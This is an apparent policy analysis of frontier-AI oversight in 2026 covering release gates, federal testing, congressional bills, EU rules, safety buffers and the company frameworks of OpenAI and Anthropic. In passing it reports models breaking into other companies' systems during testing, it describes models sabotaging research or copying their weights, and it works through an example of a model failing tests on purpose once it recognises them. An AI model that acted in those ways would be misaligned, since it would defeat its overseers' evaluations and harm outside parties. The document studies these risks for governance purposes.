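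Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that losing this head start would be a disaster. He had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached that level, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his argument but admits to being nervous, and he now expects an expensive change in how the software industry works. He adds that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox flaw, for example, an attacker also has to get people to visit a prepared website.

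Lambert is right that a dangerous skill does not automatically lead to a catastrophe. But a quiet month is weak evidence of safety when the weights will remain available for years. The October disclosures are also hard to interpret, because defenders who find and repair flaws add to the count.

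## Approval and testing before release or internal use

A release gate puts testing before release, which matters most for models with published weights. Reporting rules can only shorten *L*, the time until someone with the power to act learns of a capability, and *R*, the time that person needs to act. A gate delays *H*, the first day on which harm is possible, for outside users, who cannot misuse a model until it is released. Because the release waits until the testers and decision-makers have finished, even a slow gate is fast enough to prevent misuse by outside users, provided the test finds the capability. The gate does not delay misuse by employees or by someone who steals the model.

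### How a gate works

Suppose a company finishes a model on March 1 and submits it to a government agency with its own test results. The agency has 30 days to decide. Its testers run 50 simulated attacks on company networks, and the standard allows general release only if the model completes fewer than five without human help. It completes nine. On March 31 the agency refuses general release but lets the company offer the model to 40 security firms. The company then adds filters against requests for attacks, and after testers spend two weeks trying to get past them, the agency approves a hosted service for everyone. It would have had to refuse permission to publish the model's weights, because the model can still do everything it could in March and anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters.

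The strength of a testing requirement depends a good deal on what happens if the testers are late. Under a licensing system, the developer can't release the model until testing is finished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a weaker design, in which testing is mandatory but a developer may release its model if the testers miss their deadline. This design ensures that every model is tested only if the agency has enough staff to keep up. If companies submit 30 models a year and the agency can test 20, ten are released untested. Under licensing, the same shortage would create a queue, and after a year a newly submitted model would wait six months for its test to begin.

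A private testing firm may depend on the developer it tests for future work, while a government agency may lack staff or come under political pressure. The institute observes that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry, which would first have to be built.

Rules at the point of release come in three strengths. The weakest requires only publication. When Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented it as a transparency requirement. A developer must publish its transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys the model, so no waiting period is required between the two. The company tests the model itself and decides whether to release it. Voluntary government testing adds outside testers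 and usually some time before release, but the company still decides. Only the third kind, approval that an official can refuse, allows a bad test result to block a release the company wants.

### Federal testing in 2026

The US government began with voluntary agreements. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

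Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes a formal procedure added by President Trump's order of June 2. Federal agencies had 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking ability. A company can ask whether a model it is developing is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides after consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the company can give federal testers access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". The company does not have to ask for a decision, wait the full 30 days or hold the model back until the testers have finished, and the order gives nobody the power to refuse a release.

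The order covers hacking, so a model with a new ability to help make a pathogen could fall outside this review. The 30 days also come before trusted partners get access, not just before public release. If those partners repair software flaws, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview, waiting for the government may delay the repairs.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete but did not describe its contents. Officials went over it with companies the next day, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would see the details. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

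Little has become public since. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and received 132 pages. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they reveal very little. Around the start of November, the administration declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

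Test results are also hard to obtain. In June officials told CAISI, the federal testing centre, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI published findings on Kimi K3 in July, but that model came from a Chinese company. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff answered informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

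### Whether the review is voluntary in practice

A company can legally decline the review, but the government may still restrict its model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, on June 9. The administration imposed export controls on it within days, fearing that foreign adversaries would use it to attack American companies and infrastructure. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) adds that the White House later told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

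The Next Web describes the combination of secret tests, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview as a de facto gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) quotes critics who warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders will not learn which companies take part, what the criteria are or who the trusted partners are. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for a stronger, mandatory review, but it also criticizes the secrecy, complaining that the administration eventually lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's model without explaining why or what had made the model safe.

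The export controls show that the federal government can act quickly. It restricted a hosted model within days, whereas California took 118 days to sue OpenAI after the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. But Fable was already public when the federal government acted. Companies also cannot prepare for a limit they do not know. If a company knew in January that a certain result would block release in June, it could start building the necessary safeguards right away.

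### Three bills in Congress

Proposals to require approval or testing by law date back to at least 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit that year, before political opinion turned against regulation. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have made federal testing a condition of deployment (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In September 2026, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

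By December, Congress had three more detailed proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
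| Stage in early December 2026 | Introduced December 3 | Revised in November | Discussion draft; outline published November 19 |
| Who examines models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule at release | The company needs approval | The company publishes a report; no binding federal safety standards | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
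| Rule for internal use | The approval requirement concerns release | Emergency orders can suspend it | Evaluators test the model first |

A press release from Schiff's office, carried by Targeted News Service, presented MONITOR as a way to oversee the most dangerous AI development. Hashim and colleagues think its licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the main change would be that companies and the public could read the rules.

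FRONTIER relies on emergency powers instead. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it access to their records at any time. A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

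These powers could work quickly because the verifier is already inside the company and does not have to wait for a report. But the Secretary would have to justify the order if the company asked for a hearing, whereas under licensing the company has to obtain approval. A model with ambiguous test results is therefore more likely to be released under FRONTIER than under MONITOR. Such results are common with new capabilities because nobody has yet seen what people can do with them.

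The July bill would also have made its emergency orders the only way a federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which might have ruled out improvised measures such as the controls on Fable. Hashim (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a leaked draft Anthropic had circulated could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. A new law can thus weaken the government's position if it replaces broad existing powers with a narrow one. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's November revision turned the bill into a minimum that states may exceed and added self-improving AI as a category of catastrophic risk.

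*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes letting the government go to court to halt a model's development, internal deployment or external use if other measures fail. A judge's involvement protects companies against arbitrary orders, but it would probably make *R* longer than an order from the Secretary would.

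SAFE goes furthest because it would require tests before internal use. Jacobs describes civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose a serious and immediate danger in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills but see time as its biggest problem. The emergency power would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. If METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months held, the length of tasks that models can complete would increase 32-fold in that period, and officials would have to write standards for models far more capable than any they had tested.

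### Notice before marketing in the European Union

The European Union requires notice and documentation but not approval. Under its AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the training of a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations, or after the company learns that it will. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws. The company must also keep up-to-date documentation of how it trained and tested the model. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they put it on the market, though the code sometimes allows a delay.

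A company may have to notify the Commission while a model is still being trained. If a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations at a steady rate over 100 days, the run passes the threshold on day 20. Even if the company had not foreseen this, it would have to give notice by day 34, more than two months before training ended. Officials would then know that the model exists, which American regulators cannot find out independently, but neither they nor the company would yet know what it can do.

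A model does not need the Commission's approval before it goes on sale, although the act allows the Commission to have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled later. These duties apply to models that companies put on the EU market, so a model that a company keeps for its own research can fall outside them.

### METR's argument that a release gate comes too late

In January 2025 METR argued that companies and evaluators, itself included, had concentrated too much on testing before release. Such testing is early enough for ordinary products such as cars, which endanger few people before anyone drives them. METR's central premise, for which it gives three reasons, is that powerful AI is different because a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a model or using it internally.

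One risk is theft of the model's weights, which is possible as soon as they exist. A test could help only if it came early enough for the company to improve its security or decide against further training. The size of the risk depends on how well the company protects the weights, but no release gate can make up for poor protection.

Staff can also misuse a model. METR argues that testing before release does nothing about this if staff are already using the model by then. Testing before internal use begins would answer that objection.

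METR's third concern is that a model might act against its developers' intentions, for example by sabotaging research, copying its weights to outside computers or winning over human supporters. This could happen during internal use or even in training. There is now more evidence that models can do harm before release. Nolan reports that by August 2026 Meta had become the third large developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that a model had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. The causes differ at least partly from those METR describes. In Anthropic's case, SiliconANGLE reports, the model's instructions wrongly described its environment as a simulation without internet access. Whether the fault lay with the model or the testers, a check before release would have come too late. Even an earlier check needs a secure place to run its tests, because the harm happened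 during testing.

These premises imply that a release gate is not enough, though it can still be useful. METR itself calls testing before release "likely a necessary measure" because it can stop outsiders from using a model to commit cybercrime or learn how to make weapons of mass destruction. It asked for more emphasis on forecasting, security, internal monitoring and disclosure because companies had neglected them.

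For deliberate misuse, release is still the most important step to control, because it gives far more people access to the model. As a rough illustration, suppose one person in a million would use a powerful model to cause mass harm. A company with 5,000 employees would have about a 0.5% chance of employing even one such person, while 100 million users would likely include about 100. Employees may have fewer restrictions and more expertise, which raises the risk each of them poses, but probably not enough to outweigh the difference in numbers. The number of users matters much less for theft or for a model that acts on its own.

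### Tests during training and before internal use

If a check comes too late, the remedy is to add earlier ones. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

| When the test takes place | In time to address theft? | Misuse by staff? | Harmful acts by the model? | Misuse by outside users? |
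|---|---|---|---|---|
| At set points during training | Partly, if the company then improves security or stops | Yes | Partly; some could happen during training | Yes |
| Before internal use | No, the weights already exist | Yes | Partly; not those during training or testing | Yes |
| Before release | No | No | No | Yes |

A company can test during training by saving a copy of the weights at set points and testing the copy while training continues. If it saved a copy every 15 days of a 90-day run and spent four days testing each one, a capability would go unnoticed for at most 19 days, compared with up to 94 if the company tested only at the end. The company would lose no training time unless a test gave a worrying result.

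A company that discovers a dangerous skill early also has more options. It can remove hacking material from the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If it finds the skill halfway through training, it can also move the weights to more secure computers before the skill grows.

Tests during training are harder to interpret. A half-trained model often cannot follow instructions, so testers have to give it examples or some quick extra training to see what it can do. Even then, later training may bring out much more capability. A good result partway through training therefore justifies continuing until the next test, but the final test is still necessary.

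Requiring approval before internal use would cover many more models than requiring it before release, because staff use versions that are never released. Suppose five companies each release six models a year and use 40 versions internally. At four weeks per test, testing before release would take 120 team-weeks a year, or about three full-time teams. Testing before internal use, at two weeks per test, would take 400 team-weeks, or about eight teams. If each internal test took one day, a single team could do them all. This makes short checks attractive, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before wide internal use. A regulator could reserve longer tests for versions that clearly outperform their predecessor or that have new powers, such as permission to launch training runs.

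The rule would also need a clear definition of internal use. If it lets two engineers try a model before the test, a company could describe use by its first 200 users as a trial. A limit on the number of users, or on what the model can access, would be easier to enforce than a word such as "widespread".

### Delay and missed capabilities

Required approval or testing delays defenders as well as the company. If it delays a closed model by one month but does not delay the open-weight model that later matches it, the closed model's usual lead shrinks from about four months to three. People who use the closed model to find software flaws then have less time to repair them before the open-weight model is released. Giving defenders early access avoids much of this delay, provided that access does not have to wait for the approval or testing.

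A shorter test reduces the delay but misses more. Suppose each week of work gives testers a 10% chance of finding the technique that brings out a dangerous skill. In four weeks, they would have a 34% chance. Users working at the same rate for a year after release would have a chance of more than 99%. Doubling the test to eight weeks would raise the testers' chance to only 57%. Better access may help testers more than extra weeks. Testers who can train the model further, remove its refusals and see the company's own results do not have to repeat the company's work.

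A company that wants approval has little incentive to help testers elicit its model's best performance. Approval rules should therefore require the company to submit its own highest scores and describe how it got them, with penalties for leaving any out.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous capabilities. For example, a model might be able to complete a harmful task in 40% of attempts but recognise four-fifths of its tests and fail those on purpose. Testers would measure a success rate of 8%, and the model would pass if the limit were 20%. Running more tests would measure the 8% rate more precisely but would not reveal the 40% rate.

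Testers can make their tests resemble ordinary work more closely, compare the results with records of internal use, or train the model on a few similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. None of these methods is fully reliable. The comparison with internal use requires the company to have used the model already, which would be impossible if it strictly required approval before any internal use. Letting a small, closely monitored group of staff use the model first is a reasonable compromise.

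### Changes after approval

Critics of approval gates object that developers and users keep changing a model after it is tested. This is a good reason to test more than once, and approval can be temporary. A regulator could require a new test after any large change and let approval lapse after, say, six months. If a hosted model failed a later test, the company could withdraw it.

ARI proposes that evaluation continue after release. Under the July version of FRONTIER, verifiers would have had access at any time, and the regulator would have had 180 days to write criteria for deciding which modifications were substantial. SB 53 lets each company write its own criteria. Whoever sets the criteria should measure change from the last version that passed, because small updates can add up to a substantial modification.

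Testing a model again does not help once its weights are public, so the decision to publish them has to allow for new skills that better tools and further training may bring out later. A model that only just passes today's test should therefore stay on the company's servers.

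## If-then commitments: safeguards fixed in advance

In an if-then commitment, a company decides how it will respond to a dangerous capability before anyone has found it, so it can act on a worrying test result without waiting for a report. If the safeguards are already in place, *R*, the time needed to restrain the model, falls to almost zero. But the tests still have to detect the capability in time, and the company has to follow through on its commitment.

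### Karnofsky's example

Holden Karnofsky helped develop if-then commitments with METR in 2023 and explained them in the Carnegie Endowment introduction in 2024. His main example is a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The model reaches the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

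Once a model reaches the threshold, its developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions must not deploy the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development when there are signs that the threshold is near.

The ideal test would give novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no AI. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can have novices do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute. They can also let novices consult a human expert by text chat, see where the expert's help matters most, and turn the conversations into quick questions for a model. Most tests are simpler still and consist of questions about biology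 or chemistry. They are deliberately easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails them is very unlikely to be a good adviser. A model that passes may or may not be one, so these tests are of little use for judging strong models.

To test the safeguards, a "red team", preferably from outside the company, tries to get the model to give forbidden help. The safeguards are good enough only if the team fails.

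Karnofsky presents the rule as a compromise that people can accept now even if they disagree about when the danger will arrive. Suppose testing costs $5 million a year and the safeguards cost $200 million a year. Someone who thinks the capability will arrive next year expects the rule to require the safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will arrive in 20 years, or never, expects to pay for little more than the tests.

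The compromise is less attractive to the sceptic if the safeguards have to start when a model is close to the threshold but has not reached it. If progress then stalls, the sceptic pays $200 million a year to guard against a capability that never arrives. How early the safeguards start is therefore an important part of the bargain.

### The size of the safety buffer

A company tests its models only at intervals and needs time to install safeguards, so if it waits until a model reaches the dangerous level, it will usually act too late. Karnofsky suggests acting when tests show that a model is relatively close to that level. The gap between the level that triggers action and the dangerous level is the safety buffer.

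Suppose capability grows by *g* units a month. The company starts a test every *e* months, each test takes *t* months, and the safeguards take *m* months to install. A sudden jump may add another *J* units. In the worst case, the model is just below the trigger at one test. It then keeps growing until the next test begins, while the testers work, and while engineers install the safeguards. The buffer *B* has to cover all of that growth and the jump:

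*B* ≥ *g*(*e* + *t* + *m*) + *J*.

Suppose the dangerous level is 100 points, with *g* = 1, *e* = 3, *t* = 1, *m* = 6 and *J* = 2. The buffer must then be 12 points, so the company has to act at 88. A model that scores just under 88 on January 1 reaches 91 when the next test starts on April 1, 92 when the results arrive on May 1, and 98 when the safeguards are ready on November 1. The two-point jump brings it to 100 just as the safeguards begin to work.

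If the company pauses development of the model from May 1 until November, the buffer no longer has to cover six months of growth during installation. The buffer shrinks to 6 points, and the company can wait until 94 before it acts. Installing the safeguards before the test has the same effect without a pause, but the company may then pay for them long before it needs them.

The calculation is only as accurate as its estimate of *J*. The table shows how long the model would lack safeguards while above the dangerous level if the jump came right after the January test.

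| Buffer | What the company does while installing safeguards | Jump of 2 points | Jump of 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | Continues development | No time | 6 months |
| 12 points | Pauses | No time | No time |
| 6 points | Pauses | No time | 10 months |
| 6 points | Continues development | 6 months | 10 months |

With a buffer of 6, the larger jump takes the model past the dangerous level four months before the test results arrive. A pause in May stops it from improving further but does not make it safe. The company would also have to withdraw the model and lock away or delete its weights, and by then the model would already have been past the dangerous level for four months. A wide buffer therefore still benefits a company that is willing to pause.

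Past models give some idea of how large jumps can be, but people are most likely to be unprepared for a jump larger than any before it. A new elicitation technique can have the same effect as a jump. If it shows that the tests understated a model by 8 points, the company is in the same position as if the model had jumped by 8. Faster progress also makes an old buffer too small. If *g* doubles, the company in the example needs a buffer of 22 points instead of 12, or 10 instead of 6 with a pause. The fall in METR's estimated doubling time for task lengths nearly doubles *g*, if each point stands for a fixed percentage increase in task length.

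Anthropic's original policy mentioned a sixfold buffer in effective compute, but the company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. A rough calculation supports this caution. The company later estimated that effective compute, including gains from post-training, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, if it tested after every fourfold increase and each test took a month, effective compute would grow 5.4-fold before the results came in. A sixfold buffer would then leave about 11 days to install safeguards, with no allowance for a sudden jump. It could work only if the safeguards were ready or the company paused.

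### When companies test

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 still required new tests after fourfold growth in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements. The company aimed to reach a decision within about a month. If a result was just below a threshold, the official in charge could set a limit lower than the usual fourfold on growth before safeguards were in place.

The policy also required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. If the required safeguards were not ready, the company could use a temporary substitute that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If that was impossible, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

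Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations", which should raise an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level. In its first plan, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run them often enough to have notice before a model crossed a threshold. This promise describes the safety buffer in words, but the frequency needed depends on *g* and *J*, which nobody knows in advance. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes applying some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, which shortens *m*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a further set of capability levels in some fields. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this an improvement but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

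Google DeepMind has also said it intends to evaluate models that might show an exceptional increase in capability. This is a useful extra check but would be a weak main trigger, because the test begins only after someone has noticed the jump. By then the jump has used up some or all of the buffer. If the buffer is 6 points and the jump is 8, even a test the next morning is too late. Staff may also miss a jump that is confined to one field.

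For similar reasons, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) recommends that companies leave safety margins and specify safeguards in advance. The study scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%, so the companies could have avoided much of the weakness.

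Anthropic received full marks for how often it tests. The South Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* nonetheless lists nine companies whose policies address the frequency of evaluations, so some companies seem to discuss the subject without committing to a schedule.

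The "then" half of the commitments was also vague. Stelling and colleagues looked for measurable standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a requirement that fewer than 1% of attempts to get past the model's refusals succeed. No company scored above 10% on this criterion. Without such a standard, a company whose model crosses a threshold can decide afterwards that its existing filter is good enough. These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than its documents promise.

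### OpenAI's Astra reaches a threshold

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Critical requirement therefore covers theft and internal use, which a requirement that applied only before release would miss.

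But when OpenAI published this version, it had not yet worked out the safeguards it promised for models at the Critical level, the most dangerous, according to the review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Stelling and colleagues likewise found detailed security measures for High but not for Critical.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On the night of August 6, 2026, after a few days of tests on the then-unreleased model Astra, the company concluded that the results were so strong that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with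 Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all uses of Astra as an agent.

After more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so, and announced this on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). It had started to strengthen its safeguards at least 25 days earlier because it acted while still unsure whether the model met the threshold. It also did not have to wait for an official to read a report.

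Installing the safeguards took longer. On August 18, many tasks involving Astra were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and had not started its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. As in the buffer calculation, the pauses limited the models' improvement while engineers were still working.

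This is good evidence that a company with such a commitment will sometimes stop work it wants to do. It is less clear how much the commitment itself contributed. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks before, and OpenAI gives both events as reasons for slowing down. The company also decided for itself what to pause and when to resume.

OpenAI then began to rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had good reason to, since the old version did not say enough about Critical models. But a company that revises its rules while a model is at the highest threshold can also change the standard that model has to meet.

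The 2025 version already contained a large exception. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. If every leading company had such a clause, a release by the least careful one could allow all the others to follow.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic went further on February 24, 2026, when it replaced its policy with version 3.0. It had previously called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, explains that the new version removed this language, which had implied that Anthropic would pause if necessary.

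The old promise already had an exception, which in the 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in the second version. Under that version, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Karnofsky had recommended such escape clauses in 2024, but this one was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional.

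Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace of development and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

Whether that is true depends on how much the company influences its rivals. Suppose four companies each create a 1% chance of catastrophe a year. If one pauses and the others carry on, the total falls from about 4% to about 3%. For the pause to backfire, the other three would each have to become more than a third riskier. That could happen if they relied on the paused company's research or example, or if they took over its customers and grew faster. Anthropic gives a plausible reason to expect some such effect but doesn't estimate its size.

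Anthropic also found it difficult to specify tests and safeguards in advance. It once tried to list the required controls, but now asks developers for a strong argument that a model is safe. It revised its definition of the threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the definition had proved hard to put into practice.

Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company can spend a long time unable to show either. Pausing at the start of that period may be prudent, but the company would have little evidence to persuade rivals or governments to join it.

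Anthropic's remaining reason was that it had given itself an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, since doing so would have led to very expensive safeguards or a pause. Suppose each month of delay costs $500 million. An honest declaration then costs $3 billion if the safeguards take six months to install, but almost nothing if they are ready. The temptation not to declare therefore grows with the length of the delay, *m*, and preparing safeguards early would reduce it without giving up the promise to pause. However, early preparation may not be possible for protection against theft by the best-resourced states. Williams and Freund report Karnofsky's view that nobody can currently achieve the highest level of security defined by the research organisation RAND.

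Anthropic still promises to keep at least its existing safeguards against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do, and to delay development or deployment as needed in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead, and it will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes its lead is significant. The second is when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match.

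That leaves out a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic is worried about. In that case, Anthropic would only "strongly consider" a pause. Both promises also apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated research, so a sudden gain in the ability to help make a biological weapon would trigger neither. The policy has no threshold for hacking.

Anthropic replaced the general promise mainly with public disclosure, through its Risk Reports and a list of safety goals. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because competitors' models pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report that explains why.

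Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but later came to view it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, at the cost of falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

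They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. Anthropic would have faced public scrutiny for breaking an explicit promise, while keeping it would have given the public a credible warning. Admitting to high risk in a report while defending deployment will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding comparable transparency. And if the problem is that no company can realistically stop alone, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

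Other, less forgiving critics regard the pause as the point of the policy, and some say that employees had described it to them as binding. They think a promise was never a commitment if the company can rewrite it when keeping it becomes expensive. They also reject the idea that a careful company is being forced to keep up with careless ones, because they think a company stops being careful when it takes the same risks as its competitors.

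Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a main goal of the policy, which was meant to make the company work harder on safeguards and give regulators something to build on. He credits it with Anthropic's success in making its models resist attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons, work that required many teams to cooperate. His 2024 Carnegie Endowment text gives some support to both sides. He warned there that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low, but he also defined an if-then commitment by the willingness to delay a model until its safeguards were ready.

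Williams and Freund are probably right that an honest policy is better than a promise the company did not expect to keep. But the change makes sudden capabilities harder to guard against, and greater openness does not fix that. Without a binding pause, the buffer must again cover growth during installation, so the company in the example needs 12 points instead of 6. Anthropic has not set a wider buffer to compensate, so it depends more than before on having the right safeguards ready in advance.

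### Which failures a law could repair

Voluntary promises fail most clearly when developers are competing. If a law required every developer to stop at the same threshold, none would lose ground to domestic rivals by obeying. Foreign developers could still continue, and Karnofsky warns that incomplete enforcement of regulation can also put responsible companies at a disadvantage. Countries would need to agree on similar rules, at least for the most dangerous capabilities.

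A law could also stop companies from rewriting the rule or judging their own results. California's SB 53 prevents neither, so a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes and justifies the change. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic has a separate compliance document for its legal duties, so the state's penalties presumably apply to that document and not to the voluntary policy.

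A company facing a compulsory pause would still have an incentive to avoid declaring a threshold crossed, and even more reason to test less rigorously. The law would therefore have to give outside testers enough access to find the capability themselves. It could also treat a model as dangerous unless the company can show otherwise, as Anthropic did in 2025 and OpenAI did with Astra, so that a developer would gain nothing by testing badly.

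Even a strictly enforced rule would leave gaps, because legislators cannot set a threshold for a danger that nobody has thought of. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. A broader trigger would help. For example, a rule could require the strictest available security for any model that outperformed its predecessor by a set margin, until testers had finished with it. Karnofsky argues that many threats call for the same safeguards, so strong protection of the weights may help even against dangers that nobody foresaw.

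A law also cannot make a buffer wide enough for every jump in capability, or supply a safeguard that does not yet exist. If a model crossed a threshold that required protection against the most capable states, its developer might have to stop for years. People who think the danger is grave would say the rule was working. Others would press legislators to raise the threshold, especially if the evidence of danger was still as uncertain as it was for biological weapons in 2025. A binding rule therefore needs lasting political support, and it is most likely to keep that support if companies start building the safeguards well before they need them.

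Karnofsky designed if-then commitments for a small number of large disasters that are worth preventing in advance. Where damage builds up over many smaller incidents, he thinks it may be better to notice the pattern and react. Incident reports are more useful for that than a threshold.

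## Two cases from 2026 tested against each rule

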